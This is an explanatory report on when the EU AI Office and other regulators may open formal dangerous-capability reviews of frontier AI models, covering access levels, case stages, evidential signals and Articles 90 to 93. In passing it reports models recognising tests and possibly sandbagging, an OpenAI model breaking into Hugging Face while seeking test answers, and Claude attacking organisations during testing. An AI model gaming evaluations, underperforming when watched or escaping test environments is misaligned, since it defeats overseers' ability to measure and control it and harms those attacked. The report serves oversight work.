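# When regulators may open a formal review of a frontier AI model

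## What it means to open a formal review

A formal review is an assessment of a frontier AI model that a public authority begins under legal powers or an agreement with the developer, and in which the authority or its experts test the model. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Some of these models may be able to do things that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do such things. Developers run these evaluations themselves and invite outside groups to run them too.

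Opening a formal review requires a justification. If the developer has agreed to be tested, that agreement is the justification. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, added powers to compel developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, says that from 2 August 2026 it can demand information about a general-purpose model, demand access for testing, require the developer to reduce risks, fine the developer, or ask it to withdraw the model. The Commission needs grounds for each of these steps.

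### What a full evaluation takes

Testers usually give the model tasks that stand in for harmful ones, such as breaking into a practice network or troubleshooting a laboratory protocol, and record how often it succeeds and how far it gets. Scores are easier to obtain than to interpret, because a publicly sold model refuses many harmful requests and separate filters block others. A low score may reflect these safeguards rather than what the model could do without them.

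*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the answers, sometimes from a version of the model that does not refuse. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. With white-box access, evaluators can examine all of the model's internal computations and train the model further. Deeper access reduces false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous capability that the model has. Evaluators also produce fewer false positives when they have enough time to repeat and debug the tests.

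A formal review takes expert time, among other resources. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer tests occupy the developer's staff and can conflict with a release date. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, says few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Even so, regulators are interested in more intensive methods. In November 2026 the European Commission published a *Call for participants* inviting experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

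Leaks are another risk. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses could use it to help with a real cyberattack. Grey-box data can let an outsider infer details of the model's design, and someone who tests for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage all this with safeguards that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. They add that companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires, which suggests the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks. (One of them works at Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for full enforcement of the EU rules.) The argument from voluntary assessments is weaker for a compelled review, because a company that volunteers can negotiate who tests the model, when, and how much they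 see. The European Commission sets the terms of a compelled review under its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and for the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and what a thief would most want. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where that is needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality.

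### Who can compel one

Of the bodies below, only the AI Office has an express power to make a developer open its model to testing.

- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can compel a review, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes it as the sole enforcer of the Act's rules on such models.
- The scientific panel, a group of at most 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, cannot compel one. By majority it can send a reasoned warning called a qualified alert, which the AI Office must process within two weeks and may close without acting, under the panel's rules as SpringLex (2025) reproduces them.
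- The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, cannot compel a review and tests models by agreement with their developers.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, likewise relies on agreements.
- The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, can compel documents and testimony in an investigation, but it has no express power to order a dangerous-capability evaluation.

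### The stages of a case

A case under the AI Act can pass through six stages. "Developer" here means the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, which the Act calls the "provider".

| Stage | What the authority does | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The AI Office follows incident reports, complaints and alerts, and talks informally with developers | Nothing specific to the case, though standing duties apply |
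| Request for information | The Commission demands documents or answers by a deadline | Supply them, correct and complete |
| Opening of an evaluation | The AI Office consults the board of member states' representatives and decides to evaluate | Nothing yet |
| Access and testing | The Commission specifies the access it wants and by when; its staff or experts test the model | Give that access, without constraints that would materially impede the test |
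| Preliminary findings | The Commission sends the developer its provisional case for a fine | Nothing, though the developer may reply and has at least 21 days to do so |
| Final decision | The Commission imposes a fine or requests measures, or closes the case | Pay, or carry out the measures |

A case can end early or skip a stage. The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that formal action always begins with requests for information and that investigations may follow. Some want her to escalate faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which Pour Demain and two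 other civil-society groups ask EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, as the most severe steps, removal from the market and fines.

Developers have some duties before any case exists. For example, a company that knows it is developing a model of the most advanced class must tell the Commission. The first binding duty in a particular case comes with the request for information, well before any testing. The AI Office headed its first batch of requests, in August 2026, "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That name can mislead, because a company need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system, meaning a product built on a model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. When the request is about a model itself, the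 provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*. A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine under the Commission's text of *Article 101*, and so does one that refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine in both cases is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Press reports use "investigation" and "probe" for several of these stages. In October 2026, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the Commission had started an investigation of the two companies, but the Commission had sent them a request for information. On 4 December, a Commission spokesperson still insisted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that it had "only sent requests for information". A request for information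 is not a formal review in the sense used here, since nobody tests the model.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to launch "proceedings" against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. In the Commission's procedural rules, "proceedings" are the route to a possible fine, and opening them is a separate act from opening an evaluation. The Commission can evaluate a model without seeking a fine, and it can open proceedings based on documents alone. If the sources meant the word in its legal sense, each company could face a formal case even if no EU evaluator had examined its models.

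In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, the Commission may impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning one that holds on first examination.

### The opening standard and the final standard

The opening standard is what an authority must show, and how strong its evidence must be, before it may open a formal review. The final standard is what it must show before it may restrict a model, order changes or fine the developer.

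Under the EU rules, an evaluation can begin on weaker evidence than the European Commission needs to demand that a developer reduce a risk. One route to an evaluation starts with an alert from the scientific panel, and *Article 90* requires only that the panel have "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. To make its demand after an evaluation, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" under *Article 93*. To impose a fine, it must find that the developer did something wrong, intentionally or negligently, and a dangerous model does not prove that by itself.

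A practical reason to set the opening standard below the final one is that the review produces much of the evidence that could meet the final standard. An authority that had to prove danger first could test only the models it already knew to be dangerous. The costs of a full evaluation are a reason to require more than curiosity before opening a review, but they do not determine how much more.

### Coverage, testing and breach

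People who argue about whether a regulator should "go after" a model tend to treat three questions as one: whether the rules cover the model, whether anyone should test it, and whether its developer breached a duty.

In an invented case, a company sells access to a general-purpose model across Europe. A university team gives the model a screening test, a cheap first evaluation that helps to decide whether a full one is needed. The model completes seven of ten steps in a simulated attack on an office network, compared with two for the company's previous model. Nobody has traced a real attack to the new model.

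The rules cover it, because it is a general-purpose model on the EU market, and they would cover it if it had scored zero. (Whether it also counts as a "model with systemic risk", with the extra duties that follow, depends in the first place on how much computing power went into training it.)

There is a decent case for testing the model. Completing seven steps out of ten might mean that it could get into a defended network, but it might also mean that the practice network was easy to break into, or that the developer had trained the model on something very like the test. More screening of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, but a full evaluation might. The absence of known harm also offers little reassurance if the purpose of testing is to find the capability before someone uses it.

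The score is very weak evidence of a breach. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not forbid them to build a model that is good at hacking. This company may have found the same result months earlier, told the AI Office and added effective safeguards. A full evaluation could confirm all seven steps and still leave no ground for a fine. It could, however, support a demand for further mitigation, since a serious and substantiated concern about the model is enough for that.

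If the company has not released the model and uses it only in its own research, the reasons for testing it are as good as before, but it is doubtful that the Act covers it. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Article 92* gives the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

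In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. No court appears to have ruled on that interpretation, based on public reports. If it is wrong, the AI Office may lack the power to require testing of a model that it has good reason to test.

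A breach can also exist where there is nothing to test. In August 2026, alongside its questions on safety, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Mondaq's account links those requests to copyright and transparency. Some of the companies may well have broken a duty, but testing how well their models can hack would not show whether they had.

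## Collecting the signals that can justify a review

An authority deciding whether to test a model can rely only on signals, such as how much computing power went into the model, how it did on a quick test, or what an engineer has reported in confidence. Earlier signals tend to be vaguer than later ones. Many signals come from the developer, which knows the model best and has the most to lose from a review.

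### Training compute

The earliest signal is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which can be available before the model exists. If that number is above 10²⁵, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and treats it as a model with systemic risk, a status that the developer can try to rebut. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU Omnibus of July 2026 did not change this threshold.

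A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed to train a language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A developer can make this estimate before training starts, and is expected to under the rules. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission applies this duty even in the planning phase, because companies allocate computing resources for a large model well in advance. If a company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can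 designate the model once it finds out.

Compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the compute threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold can also miss capable models. A speaker quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The Commission can designate such a model on other criteria, but it first needs some other signal to notice it.

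The developer counts its own training compute, but a large misstatement would probably be hard to hide because training at this scale takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

Passing the compute threshold matters legally because one of the AI Office's two grounds for an evaluation covers only models with systemic risk. But if tens of models are above the threshold and few evaluators are qualified to test them, the AI Office cannot also use compute to choose which ones to test.

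### How developers decide when to test

Developers face a smaller version of the same problem while they train a model. They cannot run every dangerous-capability evaluation every day, so they run lightweight automated tests and need a rule for when to run the full set.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that technical teams test and report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set factor, and whenever the model shows a capability on a list agreed in advance. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so finding a way to get twice as much from the same hardware counts as a doubling. The recommendation is for a hypothetical US government project, but it draws on companies' policies.

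She gives the factor as two for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and six for Google DeepMind. If a model's effective compute grows 24-fold during development, a twofold rule triggers four rounds of tests (at 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the starting level), a fourfold rule triggers two, and a sixfold rule triggers one. Her figures are a second-hand summary, though, and companies often rewrite these policies.

Anthropic's rule no longer applies. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, required a comprehensive assessment of a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months' worth of further training and other improvements. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, completely rewrote the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the risks from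 the company's models. An outsider with the right figures could have checked whether effective compute had risen fourfold. A judgment about overall risk is harder to check, although a regulator may learn more from it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a severe risk without added safeguards. The company runs "early warning" evaluations and sets an "alert threshold" low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reports that the model had passed the alert threshold for one level of cyber capability but had not reached the level itself. Google responded by speeding up its work on safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse argues for the same kind of gap, with the threshold for reporting a capability well below the one for halting development.

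In the EU, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter asks companies that sign it to run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. The company chooses these points and justifies them in its own safety framework. The chapter suggests defining them by:

- time
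- training compute
- stage of development
- user access
- inference compute, meaning the computing power that the model uses when it answers
- affordances, meaning the tools and permissions that the model has

A full risk assessment is due at least before the model goes on the market.

Some of these triggers catch changes that don't show up in training compute. A company that gives an old model internet access and ten times as much computing power for each problem may well make it better at hacking without training it any further.

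The companies' safety frameworks leave too much open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" with no way to measure them.

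Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgment and that a framework may not reflect what a company does. Anthropic has also since replaced its framework. But even if a company's practice is good, the wording is a problem for regulators, because they cannot treat a crossed threshold as a signal if nobody outside the company can tell when it has been crossed.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

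Screening tests can provide early evidence, because a developer can run them during training and an outsider can run them as soon as the model is on sale. A high score may mislead, as it might in the case of the university team and its practice network, but a low score misleads more easily because a model can fail a test for many reasons besides a lack of ability.

One reason is that the testers may not draw out what the model can do. Companies add safeguards to the public version and limit how many queries an outsider can send. Charnock and colleagues say that the query limits can prevent statistically significant results. For example, a model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 4% chance of failing thirty times in a row. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators do better if they can read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, because this helps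 them distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92. This is good evidence that models can often spot a test, but not that they then do worse on purpose. Researchers call that sandbagging, and Stelling and colleagues name it as a possible obstacle to managing AI risks.

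Knowledge of a test can push scores up too. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was looking for test answers. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated, thought the main aim was to understand how the scoring worked. Either way, a regulator should want to know how a model got its score as well as what the score was.

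A third problem is that once a model solves nearly everything in a set of tasks, a much better model can get almost the same score. An authority that waited for a jump in the score might never see one. This problem affects tests of the most capable models. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours.

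Screening tests are therefore more useful for opening a review than for deciding against one. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. They recommend access to the model's internals and comprehensive information for a step-change in capabilities, or where a release decision depends on the result. A reassuring result from a black-box test with minimal information gives regulators little reason to dismiss a concern that calls for this deeper access.

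### Developers' risk reports and "cannot rule out"

The developer usually has the fullest results before anyone else. The Act requires it to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what it found, and to give this to the AI Office on request. Signatories to the Code of Practice also report to the AI Office on each model's risks and why they consider those risks acceptable.

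A developer's reports on its own model are early and detailed, but the developer has an interest in the conclusion. It chooses which tests to run, which version of the model to test and how to describe the results. Charnock and colleagues note that lasting outside access to the same version lets others repeat the tests and stops developers from picking out the runs that suit them.

A company's admission deserves more weight than its reassurance, because an admission can cost it money or delay a release. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI used similar reasoning on 7 August 2026, when it said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters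 reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Under the 2025 version, a model could reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level on 1 September.

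The August wording moves the burden of proof. When the evidence is unclear, a company that must show a capability is present before it acts can carry on as before, while one that must act unless it can rule the capability out has to take precautions. Suppose testers think there is a 40% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A company that tightens its safeguards only above 90% would do nothing, while one that tightens them unless the chance is below 5% would act. The two companies would respond differently to every estimate between 5% and 90%, and many honest estimates will fall in that range when the tests are weak.

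Requiring a company to rule the capability out also gives it a reason to pay for better tests, because it must keep the extra safeguards until it has them. If it had to act only on proof of the capability, it would benefit from tests that are too weak to find anything.

Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" is too broad a standard for a regulator. Nobody can rule out an ability that nobody has tested for, so an authority could use the standard to open a review of any capable model. There should also be some positive reason to suspect the ability, such as success on hard tasks or a steep improvement over the previous model. A developer that says "cannot rule out" after testing its own model presumably has such a reason, and an authority could fairly treat the statement as grounds for suspicion. The authority should not be able to treat its own ignorance as grounds.

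The Astra warning matched the later designation, but OpenAI made both judgments, and one case cannot show how often such warnings are right. OpenAI may also have had mixed motives, since warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it.

The warning gave useful but limited notice. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling Astra out to selected customers on 3 September, which left 18 full working days between the statement and the rollout. An authority that started work the day after the statement would have had less time than some external evaluators get, even if OpenAI had given it access immediately.

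### Whistleblowers

Technical teams will usually be the first to know about a new risk, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, so a whistleblower can alert the regulator before the company officially reports it. The European Commission opened a channel for whistleblowers at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents, and the AI Office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

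The EU's Whistleblower Directive prohibits retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law through the proper channels. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, although some member states may be late in implementing this, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The Act applies the directive to reports of "infringements", but a model can be dangerous without any infringement. An engineer who has seen alarming test results but knows of no broken rule may therefore be unsure whether the directive protects them. For her hypothetical US project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. A rule like that would suit reviews better, because a review is supposed to start before anyone has established a breach.

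A whistleblower may know only one team's work, misread a preliminary result, or have a grievance. The whistleblower's documents matter more than their motive. An internal test report that the AI Office can later demand from the company is much stronger evidence than an anonymous opinion that the model is unsafe.

### Complaints from companies that build on a model

A downstream provider is a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model, such as a legal-research tool that runs on a general-purpose chatbot model. The Act gives these companies a right to complain to the Commission that the model's developer has broken its duties. The complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why the company thinks the developer infringed them.

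The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) adds that complainants must sign the form, identify themselves and show that they qualify, although the Commission handles complaints confidentially. If a complaint leads to proceedings for a fine, the Commission's procedural rules allow the complainant to give its views before the Commission closes the proceedings.

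Complaints from customers who build on a model arrive late, because the customers are already using it. They are also more likely to be about missing documentation than about biological weapons. A developer can also breach its duties to assess risks and report incidents, but customers are badly placed to see those failures. Many customers will depend on the developer and may prefer to keep quiet. Others may compete with it and have a reason to exaggerate.

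Everyone else has a less direct route. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to any person or organisation, but it does not accept complaints about model developers' duties. The university team with the worrying test score would have no obvious complaint form to use unless it also built products on the model. It could send its findings to the scientific panel, which might then issue a qualified alert. It might also approach a national market surveillance authority, which can ask the Commission to use its powers where this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work.

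### Outside research

The university team could also publish its findings. Researchers outside the company do not need its permission to report what they find in a model on sale, and they may test for things it never considered. Stelling and colleagues found a gap here, with most developers scoring close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

Outside research usually arrives after a model's release. It has all the weaknesses of black-box testing, and the developer may have updated or withdrawn the tested version before anyone can repeat the work. Researchers may also gain attention from an alarming result. A finding that several groups have reproduced is a much better reason to open a review than one striking demonstration, but reproduction takes time.

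The AI Office also follows the field itself. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Office presented the Act's Advisory Forum with a survey of technological developments, including capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

### Serious-incident reports

The Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires developers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines for signatories' initial reports, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. They have two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

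Even an incident report filed on time comes after the event, whereas testing for dangerous capabilities is largely meant to find them beforehand. The report's advantage is that it shows something the model did outside a test, though this does not settle what the model is capable of. In the attacks that Anthropic disclosed, a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security. Such an incident might indicate a dangerous model, careless testing, or both.

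The developer also has to notice the incident and link it to its own model, which is difficult if, for example, a criminal uses the model to write part of an attack. So a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. The AI Office seems interested in how well companies look for incidents. In its first safety requests, sent on 29 August 2026, it asked about independent external evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq.

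### How the signals compare

No signal is timely, reliable and hard to manipulate all at once. Early signals come mainly from the developer, and most independent ones arrive after release.

| Signal | Timeliness | Reliability | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very early, sometimes before training | Good for the size of the training effort, poor for dangerous capability | Fairly hard, though the developer does the counting |
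| Screening test | Early if the developer runs it, usually after release if an outsider does | Moderate for a high score, low for a low one | Moderate, since the result depends on the tasks, the access and the model's behaviour under test |
| Developer's risk report | Usually before release | Fairly high for an admission, lower for a reassurance | Easy, since the developer selects and describes the evidence |
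| Whistleblower report | Potentially very early | Varies widely, and is best with documents | Moderate, since a report may be partial or hostile |
| Downstream complaint | After the complainant has begun building on the model | Fair for missing documentation, low for dangerous capability | Moderate, since complainants may be dependent on the developer or compete with it |
| Outside research | Usually after release | Moderate, and higher once others reproduce it | Moderate, since developers control access and researchers may seek attention |
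| Serious-incident report | Late, after harm or a breach | High that something happened, lower on why | Moderate, since the developer decides what to report |

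## Opening an evaluation under the EU AI Act

The AI Office decides whether any of these signals leads to an evaluation under the AI Act. Article 90 covers alerts from the scientific panel, Article 91 covers requests for information, and Article 92 covers the evaluation itself. The AI Office does not have to use all three in sequence. The Act sets no minimum amount of evidence for one of the two routes to an evaluation.

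### Alerts from the scientific panel

Under Article 90, the panel can send a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground would suit a very capable model that falls below the compute threshold.

The panel can have "reason to suspect" a risk without thinking that the model is probably dangerous. "Concrete identifiable" is stricter, because the panel must be able to point to a particular model and a particular way it could cause harm. A warning that AI is getting alarmingly good at hacking would not be enough. The university team's finding that the model completed seven of the ten steps in a simulated attack probably would be enough, if the panel thought the test was sound. The practice network might still have been too easy, but the panel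 can suspect a risk without ruling out every innocent explanation.

An alert must identify a contact point at the developer, describe the relevant facts, and give the panel's reasons. It must also include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information it gathered on its own initiative. The panel does not have to supply a test score or estimate how likely the harm is.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members. The panel has 60 members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, so an alert needs 31 votes. Because the majority is of members rather than votes cast, a vote of 28 to 17 would fail. Not voting has the same effect as voting no, unless the panel's rules of procedure treat silence as agreement. Those rules have to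 cover voting by silence.

A request for information needs the support of fewer members. If 20 of the 60 agree, the rapporteur for one of the panel's tasks (the member who leads the work on it) can ask the AI Office to have a request sent to a developer. The request is harder to justify, however, because the rapporteur has to show that the panel could not do the task without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

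Even if a request succeeds, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see what the developer supplies. If the panel then voted on an alert based on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 members in favour would be relying on whatever those three could tell them. The panel can also gather evidence at hearings with outside parties, but it has to publish the conclusions, so a hearing is a poor place to discuss a confidential test result.

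The AI Office has two weeks from the day it receives a complete alert to act on it or close it. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel answers. The rules require the AI Office to give reasons for refusing an information request, but not for closing an alert. This seems backwards, since an alert takes more votes and concerns a more serious matter.

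### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any further information needed to show that it complies with its duties. According to Mondaq, the request must specify:

- its legal basis and purpose
- the information that the Commission wants
- the deadline
- the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers

Nothing on that list requires the Commission to suspect a breach, so it can ask every developer of an advanced model the same questions, including those with no past violations.

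A downstream provider's complaint under Article 89 can also prompt a request. Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can supply the factual basis for an inquiry, though it does not determine liability.

### Two grounds for an evaluation

Article 92, in the European Commission's text, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

- The compliance ground allows an evaluation to assess whether a developer complies with its duties, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It covers any general-purpose model.
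- The systemic-risk ground allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular following a qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk. It covers only models with systemic risk.

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no changes to Article 92.

Before opening an evaluation on either ground, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board can argue against one, but Article 92 does not give it a veto.

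#### Whether an evaluation needs an alert

An alert from the panel is neither necessary nor sufficient for the AI Office to open an evaluation. The systemic-risk ground introduces the alert with "in particular", which makes it an example. The AI Office could equally act on an incident report, a whistleblower's documents, or a developer's admission that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Christoph describes the AI Office as able to evaluate a model where information is insufficient or where the panel issues an alert, which makes the alert sound like a condition of the systemic-risk ground. The compliance ground does not mention alerts.

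An alert is not sufficient to open an evaluation, because the AI Office "may" conduct evaluations but never has to. The panel can force a decision on its alert, but even a unanimous panel cannot force an evaluation.

#### What "insufficient" demands

On the compliance ground, the AI Office may open an evaluation only if the information is insufficient to assess whether the developer complies, but the information does not have to suggest a breach. It may be insufficient because the developer ignored the request or answered only part of it, or even though the developer answered everything honestly.

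A company can cooperate fully and still face an evaluation. Suppose it reports that its safeguards blocked 99% of harmful requests in its own tests. Its documents can show which requests it tried and how it counted the failures, but the AI Office might have to test the model to find out how the safeguards would handle requests the company never tried.

The Commission can use this ground only if it gathered the information under Article 91, so it must have used its formal power first. Documents that a company handed over voluntarily presumably do not count, however little they contain. The ground also does not apply if a company's answers plainly prove a breach, because those answers are sufficient to assess compliance. In that case, the Commission could seek a fine without testing the model.

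Article 92 does not specify how many rounds of questions the Commission must try or how much doubt must remain. A sensible minimum would be for the AI Office to name the question the answers left open and explain why a test would help settle it.

#### Whether the systemic-risk ground has a threshold

The wording of the systemic-risk ground sets no evidential threshold. The panel needs "reason to suspect" to send an alert, but that standard does not apply when the AI Office opens an evaluation. Read literally, Article 92 requires only that the model is classed as having systemic risk, that the AI Office is acting to investigate systemic risks, and that it has consulted the Board. On that reading, the Office could evaluate every new model in the class or pick one at random.

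The drafting supports the literal reading. The legislators set a threshold for the panel in Article 90 and a higher one for risk-reduction demands in Article 93, so they could easily have set one for opening an evaluation. A threshold would also make it harder to find dangers that nobody yet suspects, and finding them is one of the better reasons for having a regulator test models.

However, the word "investigate" suggests that there is something in particular to look into, and the one example in the text involves a concrete risk. The Commission must also give reasons when it requests access to a model, and random selection is a weak reason for demanding a company's most valuable files.

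The literal reading seems stronger on whether the AI Office may open an evaluation. The objections matter more to how far the evaluation can go. The AI Office could probably justify a week of ordinary queries on the grounds that a model is new and unusually capable, but it would need a much more specific reason to ask for the weights. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

The systemic-risk ground covers only models with systemic risk. If the panel has reason to suspect a concrete risk from another model, it can send an alert, but the AI Office cannot use this ground until the Commission designates the model. In the meantime, the Office would have to send the developer questions and hope that it can use the compliance ground.

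### From opening to access

Article 92 does not require the AI Office to announce an evaluation or notify the developer when it opens one. A developer might first learn of an evaluation when the Commission requests access to its model. Because the Commission "may" request access but does not have to, the AI Office could presumably start by testing the publicly available version, although such black-box testing has weaknesses.

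Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests, its safeguards and its other measures against systemic risk. This could save time if the developer has already run the planned test on the same version of the model and kept good records. The AI Office might skip the dialogue if it worries that the discussion would help the developer prepare the model for the test.

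The access request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Article 2 of the European Commission's procedural rules also requires the Commission to specify the technical means, components and conditions of access. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, everything that employees can access, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it.

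The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". If the AI Office is checking whether refusals hide a capability, it needs a version of the model that does not refuse. Evaluators would have good reason to examine the model's internal computations if they are checking whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. A question about copyright documentation would be unlikely to justify a demand for the model's weights.

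The Commission can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity, which can determine whether a test is possible. For example, an evaluation with 500 tasks, 20 attempts at each and 100 queries per attempt needs a million queries. That takes about 69 days at ten queries a minute, but about 17 hours at a thousand a minute.

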